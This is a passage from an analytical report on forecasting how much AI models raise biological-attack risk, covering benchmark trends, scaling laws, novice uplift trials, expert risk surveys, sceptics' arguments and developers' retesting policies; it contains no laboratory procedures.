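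Near misses also give a rough idea of what future models could do. In the AI group, 22 people made at least one of the two required DNA products, allowing for small errors, but only 12 made both correctly. A model that helped all 22 make both correctly would raise the group's success rate on the task from 16% to 29%.

Nobody has published a similar recount for the virus task, so the manual ceiling for the whole workflow is unknown. The participants also did the tasks separately, without having to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project. Each of these steps would lower the chance of finishing, but if models improved at all of them together, that chance would eventually rise more steeply.

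### Extending benchmark trends

The simplest way to project capabilities is to plot the best models' scores against their release dates, fit a line and extend it. This takes little work, and anyone can check the forecast later, but the result depends heavily on which period the forecaster uses to fit the line.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's models rose from about 44% in April 2025 to 52% in April 2026. A forecaster who extended that pace would have expected about 57% in November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, so the forecast would have predicted only about half of the gain since April. If scores kept rising from 61% at the first year's pace, they would reach 80% in about March 2029. At the faster pace since April 2026, they would reach 80% in about February 2028.

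A straight line fitted to scores also eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which has no upper limit, but they still cannot learn anything from a saturated benchmark. More fundamentally, both dates for reaching 80% are forecasts of a test score, and nobody knows which score, if any, would mean that a novice could finish a laboratory project.

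### Scaling laws and the debate over abrupt abilities

Forecasters can instead start from the resources that go into a model. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the amount of computation, data or parameters in its training. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by roughly the same proportion, about 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula

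L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Researchers estimate E and the other values by training many smaller models.

Forecasts of a model's loss can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. But loss does not directly measure what a model can do. The report also describes predicting GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, though it acknowledges that some abilities were still hard to predict.

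*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. If abilities appear this way, testing today's models reveals little about what the next ones will do. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that much of the abruptness comes from scoring. If a model must get every digit of a long sum right to earn any credit, its score behaves like p^10 in the ten-step project. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for the same answers, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed abrupt abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

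Scoring probably does not explain every case. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined versions of public language models saved at different points in training. One measure was how much better a model predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. This measure is continuous, so it reflects small improvements, yet it jumped from 0.02 to 9.7 between consecutive saved versions. The amount of training text had roughly doubled between them, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. The jump also occurred during the training of one model, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

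A half-finished virus is useless to an attacker, so the practical consequences could still appear suddenly even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that abilities grow gradually. But their argument helps forecasting, because it implies that testers can see progress earlier if they give credit for individual steps and not only for the finished task.

Snell and colleagues (2024) tried another approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They trained small models further on a task the models could not yet do. With enough of this training, the ability appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would. They varied the amount of extra training data and extended the pattern back to zero to estimate how large a model would have to be to do the task without this training. On some tests, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as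 much computation, using only models that still performed at chance level.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, this method would have given about a year's warning. It requires similar models of different sizes, which outside testers rarely have, and worked answers to train on. Using it for dangerous biology would require a developer to make models better at tasks it considers dangerous. The original tests also used ordinary question sets and involved no human user.

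### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A trial like Active Site's takes too long to repeat for every new model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reusing old human studies. For each model that people have already tested, researchers would record its scores on several public benchmarks and its uplift ratio U, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. They would then fit a formula such as

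U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + …

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much uplift tends to change when that score rises by one point. Researchers would then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a threshold.

Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted such a formula. Their table of past studies gives some reason for optimism, because newer models helped more when Anthropic compared several on the same task. On writing plans to acquire a biological weapon, the ratio was 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. On a virology task, it was 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in an earlier planning study. Its results across studies, from 1.32 to 2.1, differ by more than Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 did on the virology task, so differences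 between studies could easily hide differences between models.

There are also too few studies. A formula with two benchmarks and a constant will fit any three results perfectly, even if they are pure noise. Adding benchmarks makes this worse. Models' scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so the data cannot show which benchmark matters.

How much AI helps depends at least as much on the type of work as on the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that models made novices about four times as accurate on computer tasks, whereas Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical laboratory task with models of a similar generation. A formula that used only benchmark scores would give the same estimate for both kinds of work. Researchers would need a separate formula for laboratory work, and the Active Site trial provides only one data point for it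 because participants could switch freely between models.

A straight-line formula would also miss the sudden rises that make projection necessary. In the ten-step example, raising success per step from 60% to 70% adds 2.2 percentage points to the completion rate. Extending a line through those two results gives a 7% completion rate at 90% success per step, but the true figure is 35%. Predicting success at each step and then combining the steps would work better, if enough trials recorded the result of each step.

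Since researchers cannot ask people to make a weapon, any such formula would come from harmless substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating how similar a substitute is to the dangerous task and using that rating to estimate whether results carry over. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the substitute is valid. However, they assumed the numbers behind this estimate for illustration, and with the same numbers, a substitute with no similarity to the dangerous task would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The method would need data from many pairs of tasks to be usable.

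### Looking for warning signs during training

A developer might also find signs inside a model that an ability is about to appear. Howe tested this with 45 very small language models trained on an artificial language. The ability was continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, which researchers already knew depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. The ability could develop in 30 of the models. Howe made it impossible in the other 15, so that any warning from them would be a false alarm.

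The component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. Models that developed the component early also developed the ability early, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 models with a different width, and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

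Howe also looked for conditions that would break the rule. In a language where the component was useful for another reason, it appeared in all ten models that could never develop the ability. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early change in the model's behaviour. The fixed interval of 975 steps failed too, because changes to the training settings more than doubled it. A proportional rule, which placed the warning about 84% of the way to the ability, worked better.

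This method cannot yet forecast when a model will be able to help with biology. It works for a narrow ability whose precursor researchers already understand, and nobody has identified an internal component that develops shortly before a model can guide a novice through a laboratory project. Howe's way of judging forecasts is more widely useful. A warning sign should have a known lead time and a known rate of false alarms, and the forecaster should set the rule before seeing the results. One sign that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning failed when Howe tested it on new runs.

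### What can break a trend

New training methods can make forecasts based on past trends too low. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A forecast based on the size of earlier models could not have accounted for this method. New methods can also stop warning signs from working. In another set of Howe's experiments, the forecasting rule that best avoided false alarms on ordinary training runs gave no useful warning once the training method changed.

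Developers and users can also spend more computation when they use a model, by letting it work longer or check several answers. Vaccaro and colleagues list this among the factors most likely to increase uplift, along with better tools and further training. A test with a short time limit may therefore understate what the model could do for a user willing to wait. But more time does not always help. In Reilly and colleagues' test of laboratory decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 35 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra took five, yet their scores were practically equal. This is only weak evidence that some kinds of judgement don't improve much with longer work, because the models differ in other ways.

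If AI systems speed up AI research, forecasts based on dates will fail first. Progress that would take 28 months at the present pace would take 14 if the pace doubled. Forecasts based on computation would be less sensitive to faster research, but they would still fail if AI systems found better training methods. The speed-up has limits, because many research ideas need large experiments, and faster programming does not increase the computing power available to run them.

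Physical work can hold back progress even when models keep improving. If laboratory work takes 80% of a project's time and AI cuts the time for everything else to zero, the project still takes 80% as long. Codreanu and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026), the study Hall reported on, found that about 41% of the scientists surveyed had a growing backlog of untested ideas, while about 25% had a shrinking one. An attacker could face a similar bottleneck, unless laboratory robots or hired services did the work.

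### Do benchmark trends exaggerate or warn early?

The mid-2025 models are a strong example for sceptics, because a forecaster who treated their test scores as a measure of practical help would have been badly wrong. OpenAI's o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on practical questions, but AI helped far less in the Active Site trial than its planners and the forecasters they surveyed had expected.

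The same events are also compatible with test scores being an early warning, since scores are available long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial. By late 2026, newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the trial's participants, so part of the gap between test scores and useful advice had already closed. In a project with many steps, advice can improve for a long time before many more people finish.

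By Howe's standards, nobody can yet say how good a warning sign biology benchmarks are. Models have outscored the average expert on virology questions, but no published laboratory trial has since shown a large increase in novices' success. The benchmark result could be a false alarm, or models could still come to give novices large practical help. Howe could tell these cases apart by making the ability impossible for some models, but researchers studying novices can only run more trials. The record so far supports treating a rising benchmark score as a reason to doubt an old null result, but not using it to calculate how many more people would succeed.

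## Estimating how much the risk changes

Even an exact forecast of how many novices will succeed in a laboratory is not enough to estimate how much more likely an epidemic has become. A model that makes novices five times as likely to succeed might double the risk or multiply it by ten. The increase depends on how much of the risk came from novices before the model, and on whether the model also changes how many people try or how much harm they do.

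### From ability to expected harm

The expected harm from attacks in a given year is

attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If AI triples one of these and leaves the others unchanged, expected harm triples. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of making a virus and a 10% chance of managing everything else, so the overall chance is 1%. If a model doubles the first chance to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 2%. The other obstacles keep the overall risk low but do not shrink the relative increase.

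Risk usually rises by less than ability because a model helps only some of the people who create the risk. A virologist who could already do the work gains little from a model that coaches beginners. If a share s of the risk comes from people whom the model helps, and the model multiplies their chance of success by u, it multiplies the total risk by

1 − s + s × u

With a fivefold uplift, the risk doubles if beginners account for a quarter of it and quadruples if they account for three-quarters.

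People who succeed only with a model's help may also be worse at the rest of the project. Someone who completes difficult laboratory work unaided is probably unusually persistent and careful, while a coached beginner might not be. Persistence and care would also help with finding materials and avoiding the police.

On the other hand, AI could raise the risk by more than it raises ability. More people may attempt an attack once it looks feasible, and a model that helped an attacker find a more dangerous virus would increase the harm. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per successful attack all doubled, expected harm would be eight times as high. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates these factors separately for catastrophic terrorism. It judges that AI is likely to increase attempts and success, and that greater severity is a realistic possibility.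 It calls the mechanism plausible but the evidence thin.

### Righetti's calculation

Righetti estimated each factor for one threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five builds a known virus to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimates include only people who could afford the equipment, and cover those with a PhD in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else. The arrows in the table show how the estimates change if AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

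| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Of those, would try in a given year (per million) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(The report's summary table labels the third row as the share whom others would catch or stop, but the text and the arithmetic treat it as the share who get through.)

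Multiplying down a column gives the expected number of attacks per year. For PhDs without AI, this is 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million, or about 0.006. Science graduates add 0.0016 and everyone else 0.0005. Righetti assumes that one attack in five grows into an epidemic, which makes the yearly risk about 0.16%. The same calculation with AI gives about 1.1%. Righetti's headline figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from simulations that vary each number within its plausible range.

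In those simulations, AI raises the number of people able to carry out the whole project roughly tenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the risk only sevenfold. The risk rises less mainly because AI only doubles the number of PhDs who can succeed. Without AI, PhDs are about one in six of the capable people but account for three-quarters of the risk, because Righetti thinks they are much more likely to try.

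Nearly half of the estimated sevenfold rise in risk comes from a guess about motivation, which capability tests do not measure. Righetti assumes that people without PhDs would be twice as willing to try once AI had improved their chances. If their willingness stayed the same, the risk would be about 0.7%, roughly four times the starting figure.

Motivation is also the hardest factor to estimate. Past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Righetti also used publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents as a comparison, which suggested 0.1. The 0.03 for science graduates lies between the two. Using 0.1 instead of 0.01 for science graduates would multiply their contribution to the risk by ten, regardless of AI's capabilities.

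Success in the laboratory depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and one in twelve for a year. The median respondent in a survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. On these figures, most successes come from the few people who persist for a year. To raise the average much, a model would have to help people succeed who would otherwise give up after three to six months. The eight-week Active Site trial is fairly good evidence about the majority who give up early, but weaker evidence about someone prepared to spend a year.

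Righetti also defines the test results that would put the world in the AI scenario. In a randomised trial, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who make the virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It would also have to help people write attack plans that score 7 on RAND's nine-point scale, where teams with only the internet had averaged 3.5. The Active Site trial is the closest evidence on the first condition. Its results were compatible with an advantage of at most 6.9 percentage points for the AI group, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of that condition. The comparison is loose because the trial's tasks and participants differed from those Righetti specifies.

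Righetti estimates that if AI also helped people find a more dangerous virus, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. A laboratory trial that tests whether beginners can follow a procedure would not detect this change. The death figures are medians of the simulations. The averages would be higher, because a small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic raises an average much more than a median.

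Combined changes increase the estimated risk most. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million left the figure below 33,000. Making both changes raised it above 100,000.

Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. The specialists' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, a smaller increase than Righetti's. They had seen the draft's numbers first, so their rough agreement with Righetti is only weak confirmation. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

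The 90% ranges in the report are wide too: 0.02% to 1.4% without AI, and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Their overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference in the scenario, because both estimates share the same uncertain numbers, such as the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. If that chance is lower than Righetti thinks, both estimates fall. The calculation is therefore better evidence for a several-fold rise in risk than for any particular level of risk.

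### What experts expected from better test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, without showing them anyone's estimates (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios, in each of which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026.

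The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it rose by similar amounts for several other abilities. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

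OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, according to a comparison the researchers ran with SecureBio. Most respondents had thought AI would not do so until after 2030. AI had probably also gained another ability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

The 1.5% could not simply be taken as the experts' updated estimate of the risk, because people who forecast what will happen if an event occurs also imagine what else will be true by then. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists in 2032 may have pictured a model that could also coach a beginner through an experiment. AI reached the test score years earlier and without that second ability, so the 1.5% was less well supported.

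Survey respondents also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. That is much closer to an attack than answering questions is, yet the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for a high test score. The difference may be noise, but such similar estimates suggest that respondents took a high score as a sign of large practical help. The Active Site trial later gave good reason to doubt that a high score indicates such help.

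Respondents thought protective measures could reverse most of the increase in risk. In the scenario with a risk of 1.25%, their median forecast fell to 0.4% if leading models had to stay proprietary, companies protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. That removes about nine-tenths of the increase over 0.3%. The forecast covers these measures together, so it does not show how much each would reduce the risk on its own.

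### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

The institute compared forecasts with the laboratory result of the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (2026), by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before learning the trial's outcome. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

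| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents overestimated the novices, and the models even more. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. But 17 virologists are too few to establish that, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion from one noisy result.

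The same people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's result and answered again. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the 15 whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

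Despite the large miss, respondents lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak much less than their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus. The outbreak question covered accidents as well as attacks, and the risk of a leak from a professional laboratory does not depend on what novices can do. Respondents who worried mainly about trained attackers also had little reason to change their estimates.

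Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the probability of the outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their estimates were noticeably closer together in the second survey, after they had seen both the result and one another's forecasts. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have moved towards the group's view.

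Parry and colleagues then asked respondents what they would think if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. If only 5% of the people with AI succeeded, the median estimated risk of an outbreak was 0.3%. If 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median was 0.7% when 25% of the AI group did and 1.3% when half did. A fivefold uplift thus roughly doubled the estimated risk, and a tenfold uplift roughly quadrupled it.

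A straight line fits these three answers well. It starts at 0.2% and rises by about 0.02 percentage points for every extra percentage point of success. On this line, about two-thirds of the 0.3% would remain even if no novice could succeed. Similarly, three-quarters of the risk without AI in Righetti's calculation comes from PhDs. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the two sources define the harm differently. But in both, a large uplift for novices leads to a smaller relative increase in the total because most of the baseline risk doesn't depend on novices.

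Respondents did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. This narrow range shows how closely respondents agreed, not where the result will probably fall. In a group of 77 people, only exactly five successes would give a rate in that range, and the chance of that would be less than 20% even if the true rate were 7%.

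### Errors in both directions

Forecasters underestimated AI on a written test by at least five years. In a laboratory, they expected a success rate with AI about five times as high as the actual one.

The written test and the laboratory trial each cover only one kind of task, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift differs between digital and physical work. Someone who generalises from the written test alone will expect AI to keep beating forecasts and the next laboratory trial to show a large effect, while someone who generalises from the trial alone will expect AI to keep disappointing in practice.

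This is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of the 7% forecast for 2026. The respondents had just seen AI fail to help, and their forecast allows for very little improvement in a year. If bad advice explains much of that failure, as the recount of the DNA task suggests, newer models could do better than the respondents expected. Two surprises are too few to show whether the next forecast will be too high or too low, so they are a better reason to widen the range of possible results than to change the central estimate.

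### Why the likeliest result is not enough

The estimate should be an average of the risk after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. A person who expects another null result and uses only the risk that goes with it would underestimate the risk if the less likely results are much worse. The example below combines the survey's medians with invented weights.

| Result of the next trial | Invented weight | Outbreak risk | Weight × risk |
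|---|---|---|---|
| Another null result | 80% | 0.3% | 0.240% |
| 25% of the AI group succeed | 15% | 0.7% | 0.105% |
| 50% of the AI group succeed | 5% | 1.3% | 0.065% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.410% |

The estimate is 0.41%, over a third higher than 0.3%, even though another null result is by far the most likely outcome. A null result should lower the estimate to 0.3%, but using 0.3% from the start would count that reassurance before anyone had run the trial.

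The increase depends on the weights. With weights of 95%, 4% and 1%, the total would be about 0.33%, only a tenth above the null-result figure. Nobody has good evidence for choosing one set of weights over the other. The survey doesn't help, because a median forecast of 7% success doesn't show how likely respondents thought 25% success was.

The risks in the table are also a problem because each is the median of many people's answers, and the person in the middle for one question may not be in the middle for another. Suppose there are two equally likely results and three respondents. One gives risks of 0.1% and 0.9%, another gives 0.3% for both, and the last gives 0.2% for both. The medians are 0.2% and 0.3%, which average to 0.25%. But the respondents' own averages are 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, and the median of those is 0.3%. To do the calculation properly, researchers would have to ask each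 person for both the weights and the risks, work out that person's average, and then combine the averages.

The survey's numbers are too rough to support such a small difference. Respondents gave a median risk of 0.3% if a repeat found 5% success, but 0.2% after the real trial found almost exactly 5%. This gap is about as large as the increase in the example. The example shows why unlikely results can raise an estimate, but the 0.41% figure is too rough to quote as a forecast.

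### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that the starting risk is high enough for any of these multiplications to matter. In a review first published in December 2024, Peppin and colleagues argue that getting information is only an early step, after which an attacker must obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the agent. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no empirical study that linked information from a language model to success at the later steps.

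Biological attacks have been rare in the history of terrorism. Tin and colleagues (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 for the same years. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* reports that the database lists 209,706 attacks of all kinds from 1970 to 2020. A count of 36, between the two published counts, would be 0.017% of that total, or about one attack in 5,800.

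Most of those who did try were not very good at it. Hummel (2026) writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorists have only experimented with crude weapons of this kind that killed few people. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) finds that attackers outside governments generally lack biological skills, and that sophisticated attempts are extremely rare and limited to criminal insiders. Many terrorists also have little reason to choose a disease. Righetti notes that a contagious one could kill their own supporters and that bombs are easier.

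This is a strong argument that the risk without AI is low, and it is compatible with Righetti's 0.15% a year, but it is a weaker argument about how much AI changes the risk. Better models will make little difference if attacks are rare because few people want to cause an epidemic, but if the work is too difficult, the past is a poor guide to the risk once a model can help with the difficult parts. Most of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought the motive was exceptionally rare, but Righetti reports that the usual explanation for the absence of such attacks is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the number of past attacks does not show how much each contributes.

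A count of attacks also leaves out people who gave up or whom the police stopped early. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists believed that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, which is over 30 times as many. Others may dispute that figure because it rests on private knowledge. But the people missing from the records matter most here, because a model might have helped some of them continue. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center similarly says that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do.

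Estimates also depend on which events are counted. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites estimates of biological crime and terrorism that range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year, and many of the recorded events were hoaxes or threats. Nearly all of these incidents differ in kind from an engineered epidemic. Nine deaths in 50 years is a fair summary of what biological terrorism has done so far, but it gives little idea of the harm a contagious virus could do.

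Some of the evidence behind the sceptics' review is also old. The studies that Peppin and colleagues examined tested models from 2023 and early 2024 on information and planning, and they note that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in most of them. In 2025, Brent and McKelvey at RAND reached a much more worrying conclusion about newer models than RAND had in its 2024 exercise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* accepts that the risk may therefore be greater than earlier studies found, but notes that the two RAND studies used different methods and measured different outcomes. The later study does not show that the earlier one was wrong. The Active Site trial, which came after the review, supports the sceptics' claim that access to information is not enough. But Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

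Historical data also can't show which estimate is right. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare experts' estimates with records of real break-ins. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era as effectively zero, and points out that researchers can't validate an estimate against attacks that have never happened.

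By the rule of three, fifty years without a deliberate epidemic put an upper limit of about 6% on the annual risk. The chance of going 50 years without one would have been 93% if the true risk had been 0.15% a year throughout, and 61% if it had been 1%. At 10% a year, the chance would have been only 0.5%, so the record is strong evidence against a past risk that high. But it barely helps distinguish Righetti's estimate without AI from the one with it, and nearly all of those years passed before any model could have helped with an attack.

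## Deciding when to test again

A laboratory trial takes far longer than the days or weeks that developers usually have before a release. AI companies launched four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. In a February 2026 account for METR, Righetti, who helped run the trial, proposed a way to deal with this problem.

### Two trials a year

Righetti accepts that nobody can run such a trial for every model, and proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, and more often over time. Between trials, developers would still run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so researchers who have already recruited participants can easily give them another model to use. Measuring each model's effect separately would take more people, because each model would need its own group.

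Even on this schedule, the evidence would often be old. Righetti's account appeared about eight months after the novices started work. If every trial took that long from start to publication and a new one started every six months, the latest published result would always describe models from eight to fourteen months earlier.

Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and give them new models as they came out. This would shorten the wait for results, but few participants would start at a time. If 153 people joined over a year, about 13 would start each month, or six or seven per group. A single month's result would mean almost nothing, although a steady rise over many months could still be visible.

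The proposal works only if developers can largely undo a release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. If one release raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05% (figures from Righetti's earlier estimates), a six-month delay in tightening the safeguards would add about 0.45 percentage points. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable.

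Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the evidence has to come before its release. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial. A company that withdraws its model still cannot take back instructions users have already saved.

### What should trigger a new test

The simplest trigger for retesting is a set date, which catches changes that nobody measures, such as users learning to write better prompts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in further training and elicitation, counted in calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure their effect.

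A short interval between tests can make them worse. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing.

A second trigger for retesting is a measured jump in capability or training compute. Developers often combine the two in a measure called effective compute. A model has four times the effective compute of another if it performs as well as the other would have with four times the training compute. The gain can come from more computing power or better methods.

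Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training computation and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so effective computation grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If two years of that growth happened in one, the same increase would take less than four months. A rule that requires new tests after a set increase in effective computation would therefore adjust to faster progress, unlike a rule that requires them every six months. But a rule based on effective computation can miss gains that come after training, for example when a developer gives a model better tools or more time to reason. Benchmark scores can capture some of these gains, unless models already score near the maximum.

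The third kind of trigger is an event, such as a developer connecting a chatbot to specialised biological software or letting customers train it further. Attempted misuse may also expose a weak safeguard, or new analysis may undermine an old study, as the recount of the Active Site trial's DNA task did. An event can prompt a new test within days, but only if somebody notices it and the developer has agreed beforehand that such an event calls for retesting.

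Each kind misses something, so a sensible rule combines them and requires a test as soon as any one of them applies.

### The rules that companies have adopted

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started with numerical triggers and later dropped some or all of them. Companies can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

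| | First rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective computation or three months (2023), extended to six months (2024) | A risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable public model (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective computation (2023) | New or changed releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold (2025) |
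| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective computation or three months of further training (2024) | Regular tests, with alert levels meant to leave time before the next round (2025) |
| EU code | None | A full assessment before release, lighter tests at points the company chooses, and updated reports at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions (2025) |

At the ninefold yearly pace in Anthropic's example, OpenAI's original rule would have required tests about every four months, and Google DeepMind's time limit would have required them at least every three months.

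The version of Anthropic's policy listed as current on 2 December took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026). Each regular report covers every model that was public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, but it gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

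When a developer tests again also depends on which earlier model it compares the new one with. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic compared a new model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, so small gains added up until they triggered another. Under the current policy, the report published with a model's release can count as a public analysis. Each release could then become the new point of comparison, and a long series of small gains might never trigger a separate analysis. The regular reports reduce this problem because Anthropic must publish them however small the gains are.

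OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on events to decide when to test again. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its parameters, can require a new assessment even if the model itself is the same. OpenAI announced a further revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), after a security incident and early evidence that an unreleased model had dangerous hacking abilities.

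Companies that sign the EU code must also update their reports when they have reason to think their justification for a model's safety no longer holds. A serious incident, further training or access to new tools could be such a reason. This requirement is close to the combined rule, but companies still choose many of the trigger points themselves.

Anthropic loosened its rules because it found that the three-month schedule left teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. Its February 2026 rewrite of the rules went further and ended the company's promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI said it was better to be honest about constraints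 than to keep promises the company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

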